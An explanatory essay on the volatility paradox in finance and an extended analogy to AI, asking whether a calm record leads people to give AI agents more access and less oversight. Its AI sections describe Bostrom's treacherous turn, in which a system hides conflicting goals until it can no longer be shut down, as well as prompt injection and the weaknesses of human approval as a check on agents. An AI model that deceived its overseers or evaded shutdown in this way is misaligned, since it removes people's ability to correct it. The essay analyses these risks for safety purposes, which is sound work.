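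Regulators now make large banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It is difficult to guess how heavy these might be. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. (The bank was exempt from the full 30-day rule.)

### Stress tests and forecasts of bad outcomes

In a stress test, regulators imagine a severe recession, estimate how much each bank would lose, and check whether it would have enough equity left. A quiet year does not automatically improve the result, because the test estimates losses in the imagined recession.

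Stress tests have a mixed record. In 2009, American regulators tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The tests helped restore confidence, partly because the government had promised to supply any money that investors would not. European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of losses at its banks.

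A stress test can also miss a danger because its designers imagined a different one. In the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022, long-term interest rates fell, but they actually rose sharply, and banks made large losses on their bonds. According to its *Financial Stability Report* (2019), the Federal Reserve monitors vulnerabilities partly to help it choose the scenarios. That is sensible, but regulators used to calm may choose scenarios that are too mild.

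Growth-at-risk forecasts estimate the worst plausible outcome for the economy, usually the growth rate it has only a 5% chance of falling below. Suppose forecasters expect growth of 2% and put growth-at-risk at −1%. If credit becomes scarce, they might lower expected growth to 1% and growth-at-risk to −5%. Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone (2019) found in American data that bad outcomes became much worse when financial conditions were tight, while the best plausible outcomes hardly changed.

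Over short horizons, forecasts of the risk of very low growth can be as reassuring as low volatility, because they use measures of financial conditions that commonly include the VIX. Longer horizons are more useful. In line with the volatility paradox, Adrian and four colleagues (2022) found that easy financial conditions reduce this risk at first but increase it later, and that the later risk is greater during a credit boom.

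However, Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2020) tested such forecasts in 13 rich countries and found that none of their indicators gave reliable advance warning of unusually bad outcomes. Financial data added little to ordinary economic data. Growth-at-risk is probably more useful for describing the danger than for warning of it.

### How long one firm's losses last

Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR measures how closely one firm's distress is associated with distress across the financial system, and by construction it rises and falls with volatility. Kubitza designed a measure without this link. It measures how long the financial system stays at risk after one firm has a large loss.

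Kubitza took the worst 5% of days for a firm's share price and looked at each of the next 50 trading days. How often did the region's other financial firms, taken together, have one of their own worst 5% of days? If the losses were unrelated, the answer would be 5%. Anything above that is added risk, and "spillover persistence" is the average delay, weighted by the added risk:

persistence = Σ (delay × added risk) / Σ (added risk)

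Suppose the added risk is 4 percentage points after 1 day, 2 points after 10 days and 1 point after 30 days, and no other days are counted. Persistence is (4 + 20 + 30) / 7, or about 7.7 days. If the added risk were 4 points on all three days, persistence would be about 13.7 days. A general rise in volatility need not change the result, because it also raises the size of loss that counts as one of the worst 5%.

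The study covers 1,067 financial firms in 56 countries from 1989 to 2017. Persistence averaged 17.6 trading days. It was about 4.5 days longer during banking crises and 4.8 days shorter during stock-market booms, though the difference for booms fell to 1.9 days after more extensive adjustments. Persistence was especially short early in a boom, when firms can probably borrow easily and absorb a loss without selling.

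Kubitza tested whether fire sales matter by comparing American insurers before and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Those with the most business in the affected states had to sell assets to pay claims. Their persistence rose by 0.3 days relative to other insurers, but the estimates imply that persistence hardly changed at the exposed insurers and fell at the others. The result comes from only 22 firms, and it supports the role of fire sales only if persistence would also have fallen at the exposed insurers without the forced sales.

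When persistence was seven days (one standard deviation) shorter, the probability of a banking crisis in the following year was 3.3 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 19.4%. That average is high because it counts firms in years when their country was in a crisis, not just countries in the year a crisis began. Leverage in the following year was only about 0.5 higher, compared with an average of 11.6.

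This is some of the more direct evidence that fragility builds up while losses seem easy to absorb, but I would not yet rely on it as a warning. Without most of the adjustments, the effect on crises was about 4 points and not statistically significant. It disappeared when Kubitza calculated persistence from CoVaR or another measure that moves with volatility. Kubitza takes this as a sign that volatility hides the build-up. That is plausible, but the result also means the finding depends on one new measure. Each estimate uses five years of share prices, so the measure reacts slowly. The study also doesn't establish that one firm's losses cause another's, since the same bad news may hit both.

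### Rules that act in good times

If regulators can recognize a build-up, they should tighten their rules during it and relax them once losses are spreading. The countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III agreement of 2010, works this way. Banks must hold extra equity during a credit boom, and regulators remove the requirement in a crisis so that banks can take losses without cutting their lending. The agreement suggests a size based on the credit-to-GDP gap:

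buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The suggested buffer is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. It is zero if the gap is below 2 percentage points, 1.25% if the gap is 6, and 2.5% if the gap is above 10. At a gap of 6, a bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 would need an extra 12.5 of equity.

Most countries had no buffer to release when the pandemic arrived in March 2020. The United States had kept its buffer at zero. In its May 2019 report, the Federal Reserve judged that business debt was historically high and investors' appetite for risk was elevated, but that financial firms looked resilient. The American credit gap was still negative after the boom of the 2000s, so the Basel formula also gave a buffer of zero.

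Regulators also face pressure to relax rules in good times. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform complained in *Fed Report Proves Need To Strengthen Financial Safeguards* (2018) that the Federal Reserve was weakening stress tests and capital requirements near the peak of the cycle.

Britain did use the buffer. It had reached 1% by late 2018. The Bank of England planned to raise it to 2% but cut it to zero in March 2020. The Bank estimated that the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. It is hard to know how much of that lending depended on the cut, because the government was guaranteeing business loans at the same time.

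Better evidence comes from Spain, where a similar rule required banks from 2000 to set money aside in good years for future loan losses. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues (2017) compared firms that borrowed from banks with different buffers. In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer raised lending to a firm by about 9 percentage points and its employment by about 6. But the rule did little to restrain the boom, since firms could borrow from less affected banks. The buffers were also far too small for the losses, and Spain still had to rescue much of its banking system in 2012.

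Switzerland introduced a buffer for mortgages in 2013. Christoph Basten found that banks with little spare equity or many mortgages raised their mortgage rates more than other banks, but did not raise them more for riskier borrowers.

The evidence that the buffer cushions a crisis is stronger than the evidence that it prevents a boom. Several regulators now keep the buffer above zero even in normal times. That seems wise, because they can then release it in a crisis even if they failed to recognize the boom.

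### The warning of August 2017

The OFR's 2017 paper warned about calm markets. In June of that year the VIX had fallen to 9.75, close to its record low. The OFR thought this calm could lead investors to borrow more, insure less against losses, and trust risk models based on recent prices. The most leveraged tenth of certain hedge funds, for example, had leverage of about 15 and gross assets of more than $800 billion.

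The OFR thought the data were consistent with all three dangers but not good enough for firm conclusions, and its evidence on insurance was mixed. In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2017) cited the OFR's paper and similarly warned that calm could make investors complacent.

In June 2017, speculators' net bets against the VIX had reached about 144,000 futures contracts, the most since at least 2004, according to an OFR chart. The speculators would lose money if volatility rose.

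On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell by 4% and the VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the crash of 1987. BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) attributes much of the jump to funds that let ordinary investors bet on the VIX. Some of these funds gained when it fell, and others gained twice as much as it rose. Both kinds had to buy VIX futures after a rise, as this example shows:

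| | Fund that bets on calm | Fund that doubles the gains from a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Futures position at the start | 100 sold | 200 bought |
| Assets after futures rise by 20% | 80 | 140 |
| Futures position after the rise | 120 sold | 240 bought |
| Position the fund now needs | 80 sold | 280 bought |
| Futures it must buy | 40 | 40 |

Other traders knew that the funds would buy just before 16:15 and began pushing up prices about 45 minutes earlier, so the funds had to buy even more. In one minute, traders exchanged about 116,000 contracts, roughly a quarter of the market. One fund that bet on calm lost 84% of its value and soon closed. Dealers who had sold futures to the funds protected themselves by selling share futures, which pushed share prices down further.

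This was endogenous risk on a small scale. The main funds held only about $4 billion, yet they helped produce a jump in the VIX far larger than the change in expected volatility could explain. The VIX reached 50.3 the next day but fell to about 24 within hours, according to Reuters' *U.S. stock volatility spikes to two-and-a-half year high* (2018). Bank Underground's *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (2018), by Bank of England staff, suggests that such spikes may be sharp but short because investors who have bet on higher volatility hurry to sell at a profit before it falls again.

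No banking crisis followed in the next two years. The losses fell mainly on people who had bet that markets would stay calm. The Office of Financial Research's *Financial Stability Report* (2017) found that banks had more capital, lower leverage and more varied funding than in 2007. Markets became volatile again in late 2018, but in May 2019 the Federal Reserve still saw low leverage and limited funding risk across the financial sector.

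The OFR was right that bets on calm could make a shock worse. It did not predict a banking crisis, so the lack of one does not refute its warning. But the lack of a crisis does suggest that investors can take a lot of risk in a calm market without endangering the banks, if the banks have enough equity. Some of the highly leveraged funds caused more trouble in March 2020, when they sold Treasury bonds in a hurry and the Federal Reserve bought enormous amounts of bonds to steady the market.

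### Conditions in 2025 and 2026

Markets have been less calm in 2026 than in 2017. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (October 2025) titled its first chapter "Shifting Ground beneath the Calm" and warned that a fall in stretched asset prices could force borrowers to sell. Expected volatility in shares and bonds spiked after war broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026. By mid-April, share prices worldwide were down 8%, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*.

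According to *美联储重磅报告* (Fan Zhijing, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the Federal Reserve's November report, American shares were expensive again by November, but the Treasury bond market had become more volatile since the spring. The summary also reports that hedge-fund leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it.

Hedge funds' gross assets, including those bought with borrowed money, also grew from $3.9 trillion in early 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026, Peck (2026) reports in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*. About $1 trillion is in a trade that the IMF has singled out as a danger. In this trade, a fund takes out a short-term loan to buy a Treasury bond and sells a futures contract on a similar bond, hoping to profit from a small difference in price. Because the difference is so small, the trade is worthwhile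 only with a lot of leverage. If lenders require the fund to put up more of its own money, it may have to sell its bonds quickly.

High leverage alongside higher volatility does not fit the simple account that risk limits force investors to borrow less as markets become turbulent. Timing may explain this. If the November report had the same delay as the May report, its hedge-fund figures ended around March, too early to show the full response to the war.

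Liquidity figures need careful reading even when they are reassuring. Walker (2026), in *Hedge fund portfolio liquidity hits record $13.8 trillion*, reports that the share of assets hedge funds could sell within a day was also at a record, although their short-term borrowing had risen. One fund can probably sell a Treasury bond in a day, but many funds selling at once may not be able to.

Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, is even harder to judge by volatility. The loans rarely trade, so funds usually estimate their value, and the estimates can stay steady while borrowers get into trouble. In early 2026, some large funds stopped investors from withdrawing all the money they wanted. In May, the Federal Reserve called the risk from further withdrawals "limited and manageable", Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as ‘manageable’ risks* reports.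 Funds were still restricting withdrawals in November, and investors were taking out more than they put in.

According to Fan, companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. American household debt, by contrast, is below its historical median relative to GDP, which makes a repeat of the 2008 mortgage crisis less likely.

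Banks look strong, as they did in 2018, when they came through the turmoil easily. Their capital is close to a record high in the United States, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also describes high capital at euro-area banks, while warning about rising leverage in investment funds. But hedge funds now have more than twice the gross assets they had in 2017, which the OFR's figures imply were roughly $5 trillion. If today's funds had to sell Treasury bonds together, the losses would be much harder to confine to the funds.

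## Could a calm record make AI failures more severe?

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, pay its suppliers. At first the company caps each payment at $1,000 and has an employee approve it. After a year without problems, it raises the cap to $1 million and stops requiring approval. The agent is no more likely to pay the wrong account, but that mistake can now cost a thousand times as much.

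A calm record could make AI failures more severe in this way, much as quiet markets can lead an investor to take on more leverage. The table compares the two.

| Finance | AI |
|---|---|
| Volatility | How often routine, minor failures happen |
| Leverage | How much access and independence people give AI systems |
| Value-at-risk limit | People's judgement that a system has earned more access |
| Banking crisis | A severe failure, which does great harm that is hard to reverse |

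For AI, the weak form of the volatility paradox is that the danger of a severe failure does not fall in proportion to the number of minor ones. The strong form is that a lack of failures leads people to give AI systems more access and independence, which makes a severe failure more likely or more damaging.

This comparison is an extrapolation from finance. None of the writers on AI discussed below draws it point by point, though several argue that apparent safety can create danger. Their arguments rely on different mechanisms, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

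### When a system almost always works

People may stop paying attention to a system that hardly ever fails. *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an article on Arbital, a former website that explained mathematics and AI safety, illustrates this with three self-driving cars. A car that makes the right decision 99% of the time needs its driver to step in about once a day, so the driver stays alert and practised. A car that is always right never needs the driver to step in. A car that is right 99.99% of the time needs help about once in 100 days. Its driver relaxes, gets out of practice and crashes after a couple of months.

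The number of crashes depends on how often the car makes a mistake and how often the driver fails to correct it. An alert driver who misses one mistake in 1,000 would crash the 99% car about every 1,000 days. In the 99.99% car, a driver who misses one mistake in ten would crash just as often, and one who misses half would crash about every 200 days. The better car is therefore more dangerous only if its driver becomes more than 100 times as likely to miss a mistake. That is a large increase, and Arbital gives no data on whether it happens with real drivers.

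A human check catches mistakes before they do harm, a little like the way a bank's equity absorbs losses. If the employee who approves an AI agent's payments has stopped reading them, the agent is more independent than the company's rules suggest, just as banks' leverage before 2008 was higher than their accounts suggested.

Inattention mostly makes accidents more frequent, but it makes them more severe if the inattentive person's job is to stop a failure from spreading, for example by shutting down an agent that has started deleting files.

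### Taking survival for safety

Organisations can make a similar mistake even when everyone is paying attention. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals meant to contain it.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why NASA kept flying the shuttle despite damaged seals. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst cases happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually seal erosion became so common that it seemed to be part of how the shuttle worked. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was no threat. Vaughan calls this the normalization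 of deviance.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the same reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986). NASA officials had argued that the seals had a safety factor of three, because the gas had eroded only a third of the amount of rubber that would make a seal fail. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected any erosion. He compared it to a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam, which would mean the bridge had a fault nobody understood rather than a safety factor of three.

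Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but this was weak evidence against the engineers' estimate, because 24 flights in a row would succeed about 79% of the time even if they were right. The near-failures were much better evidence, and they supported the engineers. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights.

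NASA also increased its exposure by declaring the shuttle operational after only four flights, then flying it more often while cutting its safety staff. Besides the good record, Vaughan blames pressure to meet the launch schedule and a structure that hid the seriousness of the problem from the people responsible for oversight. NASA still halted flights when it found an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct. The calm record was harmful when the evidence was ambiguous and delay was expensive.

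The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger was particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text the AI system will read. He argued that companies let AI systems act on untrusted text, find that it usually goes well, and then reduce human oversight. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

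This confusion may be more dangerous with attackers than with O-rings. The threat from hot gas does not depend on the rocket's value, but a thief has little reason to attack an agent that can only summarize emails and a strong reason to attack one that can move money. The record from the years of low access then understates the risk, because greater access attracts attacks and makes them more damaging.

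### When safer technology leads to riskier choices

NASA's managers misjudged the risk, but people can also take more risk in response to a real improvement in safety. Safety engineers call this risk compensation and have long debated how large the effect is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of seatbelts, which can lead people to drive less carefully.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents. If software can easily undo an agent's mistakes, developers have less reason to prevent them, especially if the burden of undoing them falls on someone else. This may be harmless as long as every mistake is reversible, but it becomes dangerous if the same agent later gets permission to do something nobody can undo, such as sending out confidential files.

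Competition can make risk compensation much stronger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states racing to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Both states know the risks, and each can wait, use a modest version that it understands fairly well, or use a powerful version that is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both.

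The table applies the numbers behind one of their charts to two equally advanced states. For each state, a disaster is just over three times as bad as losing the race. Each attempt at the modest version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

| Chance that the powerful version causes a disaster | What both states use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Modest version | 9% |
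| 20% | Powerful version | 21% |
| 8% | Powerful version | 8% |

At 22%, neither state gains by switching to the powerful version if its rival holds back, but at 20% each does. A small improvement in safety therefore more than doubles the chance of disaster, and the powerful version has to become much safer before the race is as safe as it was at the start.

Safety improvements are less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, because they would already be using the powerful version. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result from another model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high.

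A complete reversal like the one in the table is probably rare. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Trager, considers it "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it depends on restrictive assumptions. The group expects risk compensation to cancel some or all of the benefit of safer technology more often than it makes things worse. It compares the developers' choice to the trade-off between risk and return in investing. If developers are already using the most powerful system they can build, they cannot take more risk, so they get the full benefit of safer technology.

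Like Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, these models compare worlds with different known risks, so nobody in them learns from a calm record. But they suggest what could happen if a calm record misled people. Suppose the true risk of the powerful version stayed at 22%, but a quiet period convinced both states that it had fallen to 20%. They would both switch to the powerful version, and the chance of disaster would rise from 9% to 23%.

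### Does safety work only delay the fall?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), three philosophers, argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could be harmful even if nobody responds to them by taking more risk. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

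1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

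It follows that we should not work on AI safety. Because this conclusion seems so implausible, the philosophers present the argument as a puzzle and ask which premise we should give up. They do not object to ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous later.

The philosophers doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, which is one reply to the claim that failure is certain. They point out that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires far more precision than destruction does. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a temporary lapse could cause a disaster.

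Another reply is that we could limit the damage when a failure happens. The philosophers think this would face the same obstacles, and some harm, such as death, cannot be undone. But they accept that some measures might both prevent failures and make them less severe, just as handles on a rock face could help keep a climber from falling and give her something to grab if she fell.

A third reply is that we should consider everything that happens, not only the first failure. People might learn from a failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. The philosophers describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but is obviously still right. They answer that the case of AI is less clear, because a small early disaster might prevent a later one.

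Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, the potential damage doubles every year, and the danger ends after ten years.

| Yearly chance of a failure | Chance of ten years without one | Expected damage if the first failure ends AI development | Expected damage if development continues regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 512 |
| 10% | 35% | 45 | 102 |
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 10 |
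| 0.1% | 99% | 1 | 1 |

If the first failure ends development, cutting the yearly risk from 50% to 10% makes things much worse, as the philosophers would predict, but cutting it to 0.1% makes things better than they were at 50%. If development continues after failures, every reduction in risk helps. The philosophers' argument is strong only if very high safety can't be achieved and an early failure would stop or greatly slow the development of AI. They give reasons for the first condition but much less support for the second.

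They suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will bring dangerous systems sooner. This comes close to the strong form of the volatility paradox.

### When good behaviour is a strategy

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined decades in which AI systems gradually take over tasks such as driving. Accidents happen occasionally, but smarter systems have fewer of them, so people learn that smarter means safer. Bostrom warned that this could be true of weak systems but stop being true as systems grow more capable. In what he called the treacherous turn, a capable system with goals that conflict with ours might cooperate while people could still shut it down, then turn against them when they no longer could.

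The models of the volatility paradox contain nothing like this, because a mortgage security does not keep its price steady in order to win investors' trust. (A swindler like Charles Ponzi may build up trust in this way, but that is a deception by a person.)

The better an AI system can hide its goals, the less a calm record reveals about them. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system is only pretending to cooperate. If a pretender would behave perfectly, it would complete 1,000 tasks without trouble, just as a trustworthy system would, so the chance should still be 10% afterwards. If a pretender gives itself away once in 1,000 tasks on average, the same record lowers the chance to about 4%.

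*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that current systems already have the building blocks of a treacherous turn: they can deceive, understand their own situation and plan. These abilities do not show that any system has hidden goals, but they make good behaviour weaker evidence of safety than it would be in a system that could not deceive.

### The case for trusting a good record

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that an AI system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything important.

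Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers don't have to rely on a system's record of good behaviour, because they can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

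Some AI safety researchers make a similar prediction about the most extreme risks. They expect smaller failures with the same cause to come before any failure that threatens humanity, and they expect people to notice, understand and fix the problem. Other researchers doubt that people will fix the cause rather than patch the symptom. They also suspect that very capable systems will have new kinds of problems that never appear in a milder form.

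Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares share these doubts. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and correct them. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect future warnings to be ambiguous and easy to explain away.

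Understanding a machine doesn't guarantee that people will repair it properly either. NASA's engineers could take the shuttle's boosters apart after each flight, but they dealt with the O-rings by adding heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, these repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

Commercial aviation is a much more encouraging example. Yudkowsky and Soares report that American regulators investigate every crash in great detail, and that fatal accidents now happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. Airlines also record near-misses. During this long calm, flights have become more frequent and aircraft larger, but deaths have not increased. So a good safety record need not create danger if people keep investigating small problems.

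A good record is also evidence of safety, though people can easily overestimate how much it proves. Suppose an AI system completes 1,000 similar, independent tasks without a severe failure. If its true rate of severe failure were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. The record practically rules out a rate of 1%, which would produce a clean record in only about one of every 23,000 sets of 1,000 tasks.

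But a rate of 0.3% would still mean 300 severe failures in 100,000 tasks. The true number could be zero, though the record can't rule out 300. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, we would need about 300,000 tasks without a severe failure.

The calculation also assumes that the new tasks are like the old ones, and this is the main weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In their account, as in the strong form of the volatility paradox, a system with a good record is given more access. This is safe if performance in minor tasks predicts performance in important ones, but one of their own examples suggests that it may not. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

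### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

AI has no market price that spreads losses from one owner to another. If one company's agent deletes a database, other companies' agents do not become more likely to delete theirs. A flaw in a widely used AI model could cause many failures at once, but those failures would share a cause rather than trigger one another. There is therefore much less reason to expect a small AI failure to grow into a severe one, the way a small loss can in a fire sale.

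Companies using AI could respond to a warning more easily than banks can. When banks all cut their leverage in a crisis, they make each other's positions worse, but a thousand companies could restrict their AI agents on the same day without harming one another. Restricting the agents would be harder for companies that no longer had staff who could do the work.

No standard formula ties an AI system's permissions to its past failures, either. A company that sees half as many AI failures may give its agents much more access, slightly more or no more, so nobody can calculate the effect of a calm record in advance, which is possible with a value-at-risk limit. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes giving each agent a reputation score that falls whenever someone has to undo its mistakes. If companies used these scores to set permissions automatically, they would have something quite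 like a value-at-risk limit, and it too would tend to allow the most exposure after a quiet period.

AI systems also change with each release, so part of a calm record may come from versions no longer in use. If four successive versions each completed 250 of the 1,000 tasks, the latest version's record rules out only failure rates above about 1.2%, or 1,200 failures in 100,000 tasks. The earlier results are still relevant if the new version is similar, but it may have new faults as well as fixes. Banks had a comparable problem with the new mortgage securities before 2008.

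Finally, access can grow for reasons unrelated to calm, just as cheap credit can increase borrowing. A company that fears its competitors may give its agents more freedom even after a bad year. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. To support the strong form, researchers would have to show that people gave AI systems more access because little had gone wrong, not only because they were rushing to keep up with competitors.

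## Do people give AI systems more freedom when little has gone wrong?

People give Claude Code, a popular AI agent that writes and runs software, more freedom as they gain experience with it, but nobody has shown that they do so because little has gone wrong. Its developer, Anthropic, can see how much users let the agent do without their approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

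| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

The first row compares people with fewer than 50 sessions to people with 750. The second starts from people with about 10.

The longest turns also got longer. One in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and more than about 45 minutes by early January 2026. This growth was steady across Anthropic's model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. But the typical turn still took about 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

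### Complacency, trust or a new way of supervising

The strong form of the volatility paradox predicts the rise in automatic approval, because each session without a disaster makes the next approval seem less necessary. The rise in interruptions seems to contradict this, since complacent users should interrupt less. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

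That is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of attention than they seem. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. If users interrupt only in the sessions they approve automatically, and all sessions have the same number of turns, then new users interrupt 5 of every 20 automatically approved turns (25%) and experienced users interrupt 9 of every 40 (about 23%). In this extreme case, experienced users pay no more attention to each of these turns than new users do.

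Most interruptions also do not seem to be about safety. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% they found it slow or excessive. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

A third possibility is that users are right to trust the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It makes sense to check a more reliable agent less often. However, a higher success rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about rare and severe failures, which may not occur even once in several hundred sessions.

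The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. The approval figures include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted a more independent agent from the start, and people who were disappointed with the agent may have stopped using it. Either could produce the pattern in the table even if nobody's trust changed.

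Agents also had most of this freedom in work with limited stakes. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%. But people were less involved in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest work (87%). Anthropic's own model estimated these figures, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

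### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Psychologists have studied inattention to automation for decades, mostly in aviation. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to fly a simulated plane while monitoring an automated system that corrected engine faults but sometimes missed one. People noticed about 33% of the misses when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. They watched more carefully when the system's performance was volatile, which resembles the volatility paradox. They also did well when monitoring was their only task, so their inattention was partly due to having other tasks.

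Rare problems are easy to miss even without automation. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues (2005) had people search pictures for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. But total misses still fell, from 3.5 per hundred pictures to 0.3, because targets were 50 times rarer and people were only about four times as likely to miss them. Arbital's example of the nearly perfect car depends on a much steeper decline in attention than this.

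*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested how closely people check what AI agents do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, gave them coding work, and at some point in each session asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

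The decline fits the idea that a quiet session dulls attention, but this explains only a small part of the failure, because 83% of the testers approved the command even early on, and this rose to 95%. Most people were hardly reading the requests from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone working on a real project.

Real users don't seem much more careful, though. They approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, up from the 93% that Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reported earlier. An agent that asked only for sensible things would also get a high approval rate, so the figure may not reflect carelessness. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, so they can evidently be critical when a decision seems worth their time.

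### Less human approval and less harm

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. OECD's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classed the launch as a hazard because an agent that acts without human approval could plausibly do harm. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

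The evidence so far suggests that the change made Claude Code safer. In the experiment, the automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

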